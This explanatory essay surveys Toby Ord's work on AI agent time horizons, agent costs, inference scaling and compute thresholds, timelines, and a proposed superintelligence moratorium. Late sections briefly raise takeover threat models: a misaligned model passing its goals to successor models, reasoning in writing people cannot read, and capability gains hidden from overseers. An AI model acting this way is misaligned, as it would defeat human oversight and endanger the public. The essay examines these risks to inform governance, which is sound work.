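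Ord accepted this within days. He gave little weight to the better fit, since an extra parameter always improves the fit, but he was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated 4 February 2026, he withdrew the half-life hypothesis and took about 0.6 as the typical k for agents. At that value, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time an agent gets twice as far into a task. For people, with a k of 0.37, it drops by more than a third. That k also gives people a 22% chance of success at 12 hours, which matches what METR observed.

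With the correction, an agent with a 10-hour horizon has about a 35% chance of completing a 20-hour task, since (t/h)^k is 2^0.6, or about 1.52, and 2^(−1.52) is about 0.35.

| | Half-life model (k = 1) | Weibull, k = 0.9 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | half a minute |

So agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. The correction also means he was wrong to claim in his first essay that, whatever the shape of the curve, horizons double only if the hazard rate halves. With k at 0.6, cutting the hazard rate by a third is enough.

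The 99% horizon matters most for work where failure has serious consequences, and it depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's log-logistic for seven, with the log-logistic slightly ahead overall. Yet Ord reports that the log-logistic implies a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull does, which would be ten minutes for the agent in the example. The ratio depends on the fit. If the agent's 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon, then β = 1 in METR's formula and the 99% horizon is six minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them. Measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

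### Do agents really get safer as they go?

Ord warned in his first essay that some tasks may be harder than others of the same length, and that averaging over them makes the hazard rate seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. This warning also applies to his second essay. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. It succeeds on 28% of four-hour tasks and 13% of eight-hour tasks, where the squaring rule would give 8%. The eight-hour rate exceeds 8% because nearly all of those successes are on the easier tasks, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

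Tasks of the same length do differ this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at two hours therefore mostly means that an agent can do some tasks of that length and not others.

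Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show that the hazard rate falls within a task. Even if the rate is constant or rising within each task, the right mix of difficulties can produce a log-logistic or Weibull curve with a falling hazard rate. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Requiring two runs to succeed doubles the total hazard, so if the rate is constant, an agent should succeed on both runs of a one-hour task about as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the single task with the same success rate must be longer than two hours.

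Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. The runs pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models in the older data and for nine out of ten strong models in the newer data, but for none of those ten when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed on people. These results assume that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. METR never tested one task at several lengths, so nobody can check the second assumption.

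Ord's retraction therefore overread the evidence, as his original inference had. The Weibull remains a reasonable summary of how often agents succeed at tasks of each length, and the 35% in the example stands. But the evidence doesn't support the title of the February essay, which is a claim about what happens during a task, or his earlier inference that agents recover badly from mistakes.

### The hourly cost

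Longer horizons are less impressive if companies get them by spending more on each task. Ord had already argued that most recent gains came from longer reasoning. He noted that over seven years, models had grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, dated 22 December 2025, he defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the hours the task takes a person. If horizons and costs both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster, METR's trend becomes "the Formula 1 of AI performance", showing what is possible at a price few would pay.

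Ord asked METR for its costs but learned that he couldn't use them to answer his question. METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and often well beyond that, so its total spending can be many times what the result required. He instead used a chart published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so any fixed hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1.

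For each model, Ord found the cheapest such line that touched the curve, and called the point where they touch the model's "sweet spot". The model's hourly cost is lowest at this point, and each extra dollar beyond it adds less to the horizon. He also marked a "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, though he admitted that this cutoff was somewhat arbitrary.

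At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They were far more expensive near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve went flat. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and he expected practical use of agents to fall further behind METR's trend.

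Ord acknowledged weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covered only a few models, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated a trend line. Some curves jumped at the end because certain models gave their answers only at the last moment. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, which was particularly expensive. This last problem is serious because the upward trend depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5, which combined long horizons with the highest costs.

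### A more direct measurement

In 2026 a critic on LessWrong used METR's records of individual runs to estimate the cost of each one from token counts and model prices. On tasks near a model's 50% horizon, successful runs by recent models cost roughly 3% of what a person would have charged, and that share had not risen as horizons grew. The critic then counted a task as done only if the agent finished it within a spending limit. Even with a limit of 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 an hour at Ord's rate for an engineer, the horizon doubled about every three months, much as it did with no limit.

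The two analyses disagree because the money axis on METR's chart shows the maximum an agent may spend on a task. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on each one-to-two-hour task it solved, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. A higher budget lets the agent finish a few expensive tasks of four hours or more, and those successes raise the horizon calculated for the whole set. Ord was in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of about an hour and a half. The critic estimated that this overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

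The run records come closer to measuring what Ord defined, but they have faults too. Successful runs are probably cheaper than average, METR ran different models with different supporting software, and the critic had to guess how the tokens divided between input and output, which are priced differently. A buyer also pays for failed runs, and including them raised the figures noticeably for o1 and o3. But if an agent succeeds half the time and a success costs 3% of a person's fee, a failed run would have to cost more than 30 times as much as a successful one for the agent to cost as much as the person. A buyer can still use Ord's chart to budget for a model's full horizon, but the chart is poor evidence that an hour of an agent's work costs nearly as much as an hour of a person's.

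Low prices do not make an agent useful far beyond its horizon, though. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the agent with a 10-hour horizon needs 256 attempts on average to complete an 80-hour task under the half-life model, and about 11 under the Weibull with k = 0.6. But the GPT-5 results suggest that many failures are on tasks the agent never solves, and more attempts at those waste money.

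Prices for a given level of ability also fall quickly. Epoch AI's estimated rate is very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, even o3's $350 an hour, the highest figure in Ord's essay, would drop below the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. A model that started at ten times the human price would take 12 to 17 months to match it. Ord predicted that the delay would keep growing, but that would require each new record-holder to start further above the human price than the last, and the run records show no such pattern.

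### METR's figures for November 2026

METR's original tasks soon became too easy. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. By March the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, advised against taking the estimate literally. That month METR (2026) also reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

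The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as two people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

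On 20 November 2026 METR published results on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so the original trend of doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026.

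The 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

With this faster doubling, reliable agents would also arrive sooner, if horizons at every success rate keep doubling at the same pace. Under the half-life model, the 99% horizon needs about six doublings to reach today's 50% horizon, which would now take less than two years instead of Ord's four. Under the Weibull model with k = 0.6, it needs about ten doublings, or roughly three years.

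## 2025 to 2026: from compute thresholds to a moratorium on superintelligence

Several laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), Ord argued that such rules could miss powerful models if companies now get much of their improvement from inference. He thought the consequences would depend on whether companies use the extra inference to answer users or to train the next model inside the lab.

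### Longer thinking for users

Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a model could then run millions of copies of it. If the model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level of ability, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at first, so its release changes the world less abruptly. The first systems to match people at a job would also cost more to run. Ord thought they might even cost more than the people, which would give researchers and world leaders a chance to examine them before they transformed the economy. In software, however, agents' successful runs have so far cost around 3% of a person's fee.

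Ord also expected a model's weights (its parameters) to matter less. Anyone who steals them, or downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for all the inference. Governments would find AI harder to track, because a company can spread inference over many data centres, while training works best in a single large one.

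The argument about weights only holds for people who want to run a model at scale, as Ord's own formula for a model's lifetime compute shows. Leaving out post-training, it is

C ≈ ND + dNI,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions users ask and I the number of tokens per answer. Ord's rough figures for a model at the level of GPT-4 are D = 10^13 and I = 10^3, so inference overtakes training only after 10 billion questions. Someone with a single question could make the answer a million times longer and still use only a ten-thousandth of the training compute.

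A terrorist who wants help with one biological weapon could therefore afford a lot of inference, so more models would be good enough. Ord (2025) added this point in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of the essay that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in October. He also softened his claim, writing that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights and the risks of open weights. Even that may be too strong, since misuse by a few people is one of the main reasons to guard weights.

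### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Both state laws put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Ord estimated how far extra inference could raise a model's performance above such a threshold. Earlier studies had suggested that an extra order of magnitude of inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference gains 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, so it performs like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. By the same rule, with about 27 times the usual inference it would match a model trained at the EU's threshold, and with about 720 times it would match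 one trained at the American threshold.

These figures are rough, since the studies gave values from 0.5 to 1, which puts the result of Ord's example anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. Many methods of using more inference also stop helping at some point. In February Ord thought companies were quickly overcoming this, because o3 had used 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. In the October version he kept the example but said that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

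In February Ord had also written that inference scaling might end up "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but in October he wrote that it would "complicate" the strategy and that regulators need not abandon it. Models trained with the most compute also benefit from more inference compute, and are still likely to be the most capable. The later view seems right. If all models gain about equally from inference, a threshold still separates the strongest from the rest, although the models just below it are more capable than lawmakers expected.

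None of the three laws counts the inference compute used to serve users towards its threshold. SB 53 does count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and Ord notes that the EU's total includes inference used during training. The EU has done the most to address the problem. Its Code of Practice requires developers to account for inference compute, and its AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Ord suggests that regulators rely more on capability tests run with plenty of inference compute, though SB 53 would not allow them to. He also considers a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to reason at length, but this would make the rules more complicated and their boundaries less clear.

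### Improvement out of sight

Developers can also use inference to improve the next model. A developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, and within three days it could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

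Ord thought the method might work for language models and would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help produce better AI systems. He also thought it might level off quickly, need ever larger models, or take years of engineering. In October he added that nobody had yet seen a lab succeed with it on language models, which "should give pause".

If it did work, outsiders might not find out. The EU's rules require oversight only when a developer places a model on the EU market, so a company could keep making a model more capable in private. Politicians and voters would have no chance to try the best systems and would be less prepared when a company released one. Ord therefore wanted governments to make companies disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

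### Broad timelines

How long governments have to act depends on when AI will transform the world. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when this will happen, and that people should plan for that uncertainty. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years.

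His main reason for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree. Amodei said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for AI that could do all remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that the experts who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Many of these experts also have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting powerful AI early. In March 2026 his most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval extended past 2050.

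Ord compares a government minister in this position to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten, the mayor can't just pick the more convenient date. The town needs an evacuation plan now and should start on earthworks that will take years to build.

Ord thinks governments do too little about the possibility that transformative AI will come soon. He worries that people already working on AI safety may rely too heavily on it coming soon. If it arrives in 2035, there will be a president nobody can now predict, and perhaps different leading companies and a much stronger Chinese chip industry. Plans tailored to today's politics might then be useless. A new research field, an organisation or a treaty might take five or more years to produce results.

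A five-year project with a 20% chance of coming too late keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord used to think there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, but he now finds that argument weaker. Direct work on AI safety does have an extra advantage now, because fewer people are doing it than will be later. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would remain their best about half the time after accounting for these considerations. He wants different people to specialise in different dates so that the community covers the range.

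### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

The strongest case for early dates is that AI will soon take over AI research and speed it up without limit. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord said this was credible but would probably not happen.

Ord expects thousands of researchers and AI systems to work together, with the AI doing a growing share. This is more gradual than the process people once imagined, in which a single program rewrites its own code until it becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. Researchers also have to choose experiments, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new designs, so coding may not be what holds them back. Ord did not think AI had shown it could do these other tasks. Even with AI that could do everything a human researcher does, progress might level off as the problems became harder. Ord accepts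 that growth could be explosive if better AI comes mainly from many small improvements rather than from rare new ideas.

He also doubted that skills would improve evenly. Reinforcement learning had made models much better at mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. To learn to run a café the same way, a model would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. A superintelligent system might therefore be like a brilliant graduate when first deployed, with great potential but without the experience and relationships that senior jobs require. Ord guessed that it would need six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job.

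Ord saw four dangers even if self-improvement speeds up progress only for a while. Research on capabilities might accelerate more than research on safety. A misaligned model that helps to design its successor could pass its goals on to a whole line of models. If five years of progress happened in one, society could miss the smaller accidents it usually learns from. The leading company could also pull far ahead. If it starts a year ahead of a rival and moves five times as fast for a year while the rival keeps its old pace, its lead grows to five years' worth of progress.

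### The case for a moratorium

Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because development resumes by default after a pause, while a moratorium stays in place until someone makes a convincing case for lifting it. He argues that nobody has shown superintelligence to be safe, and that a few companies have no right to impose such a risk on everyone else. Even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He has not settled what the moratorium should prohibit. It might cap capabilities, limit how much they can rise each year, or restrict the compute and tokens that companies use for AI research.

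The United States and China would both have to agree to a moratorium. Ord thinks this is more plausible than most people assume, because leaders will be able to see the danger as systems improve. He also thinks racing to build superintelligence first is a poor alternative, since a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack before that happened.

Verification is the main obstacle. Ord says many people who call it impossible have thought about it for less than a day. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union proved they were giving up bombers by sawing them in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suggests that countries could destroy AI chips in matching numbers, allow inspections, or build chips that stop working unless they can report their location.

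The comparison with bombers is less useful for undeclared chips. A bomber on a runway is easy to count, but Ord says that many chips are untracked and that nobody knows how many have been smuggled into China. His 2025 essay adds another difficulty, because inference can improve a model without a single large data centre for inspectors to find. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on compute. Ord cited a threefold yearly improvement in *The Scaling Paradox*. At that rate, developers could do with a given amount of compute after five years what had previously taken 243 times as much. Regulators enforcing a moratorium through a compute limit would have to keep lowering the limit or test capabilities directly.

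Another objection is that chips would pile up during a moratorium and many companies would wait just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it ended. Ord accepts that this could happen, but replies that a lasting ban may come to seem normal and discourage investors from paying for those chips. He adds that governments could extend the ban to the few companies that make the essential chipmaking equipment.

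He also puts more trust in moral norms than most people who write about AI. Scientists could try to clone humans, but hardly any want to. Ord hopes researchers will come to feel the same way about some kinds of AI research, starting with work that would make models reason in writing people can't read. He thinks companies are already reluctant to do such work.

### The evidence so far

In July Ord had been impressed that AI had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. But he said that choosing good questions and inventing new branches of mathematics mattered more than proofs, and that AI had done neither, though he did not claim it never would. Calculators and algebra software had already taken over much of mathematicians' work without ending the profession, and he thought automated proofs might likewise free mathematicians to choose questions and build theories.

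Computers can check proofs, so the result fits Ord's view that AI improves fastest where it can get automatic feedback. Erdős had also already posed the question decades earlier. But the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related, which gave mathematicians new ideas to work with. That makes it riskier to assume that AI research needs a kind of originality that models lack.

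More direct evidence came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Taken literally, that guess implies that Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

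Ord had complained in July that people remember a single forecast and forget the error bars, and this estimate is easy to misread that way. A value of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing has changed, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic is making nearly three years of progress in one. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate.

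The strongest challenge to METR's explanation is nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI in large-scale reinforcement learning. If AI assistance had produced a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024, the best models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, but each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's doubling, because agents were too weak at the time.

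METR didn't rely on the graph alone. It also interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, and Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't properly judge between the two explanations. This is close to what Ord feared in his essay on governance, and it supports his call for disclosure more strongly than anything he could cite at the time.

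If METR is right, one of Ord's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion is weaker, because AI would have made research much faster before showing that it could set the direction of that research. His other reason, that progress may level off later, is less affected. Similarly, Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large gain, though the shortage could still slow progress later.

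Other forecasters moved further. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that many people changed their forecasts a great deal after METR's assessment. Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months".

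Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but thinks people have revised their views too much. He advises readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a mostly normal life in 2029, which is very close to Ord's position.

Ord based his March forecast partly on what other experts believed, though, so by his own reasoning it should now move earlier. As an illustration, giving two-thirds weight to his 10% chance of transformative AI within three years and one-third to a forecast of 50% produces about 23%. The range stays wide because most of the weight is still on Ord's original forecast, but the early dates deserve much more attention than before.

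This weakens his argument for slow projects less than it weakens his dates. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives first, a five-year project has to be worth more than 1.25 times as much as a quick one to be the better choice. The threshold rises to twice as much at 50% and five times as much at 80%. Ord told Wiblin that some long projects have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives, and those would be worth starting even at 80%.
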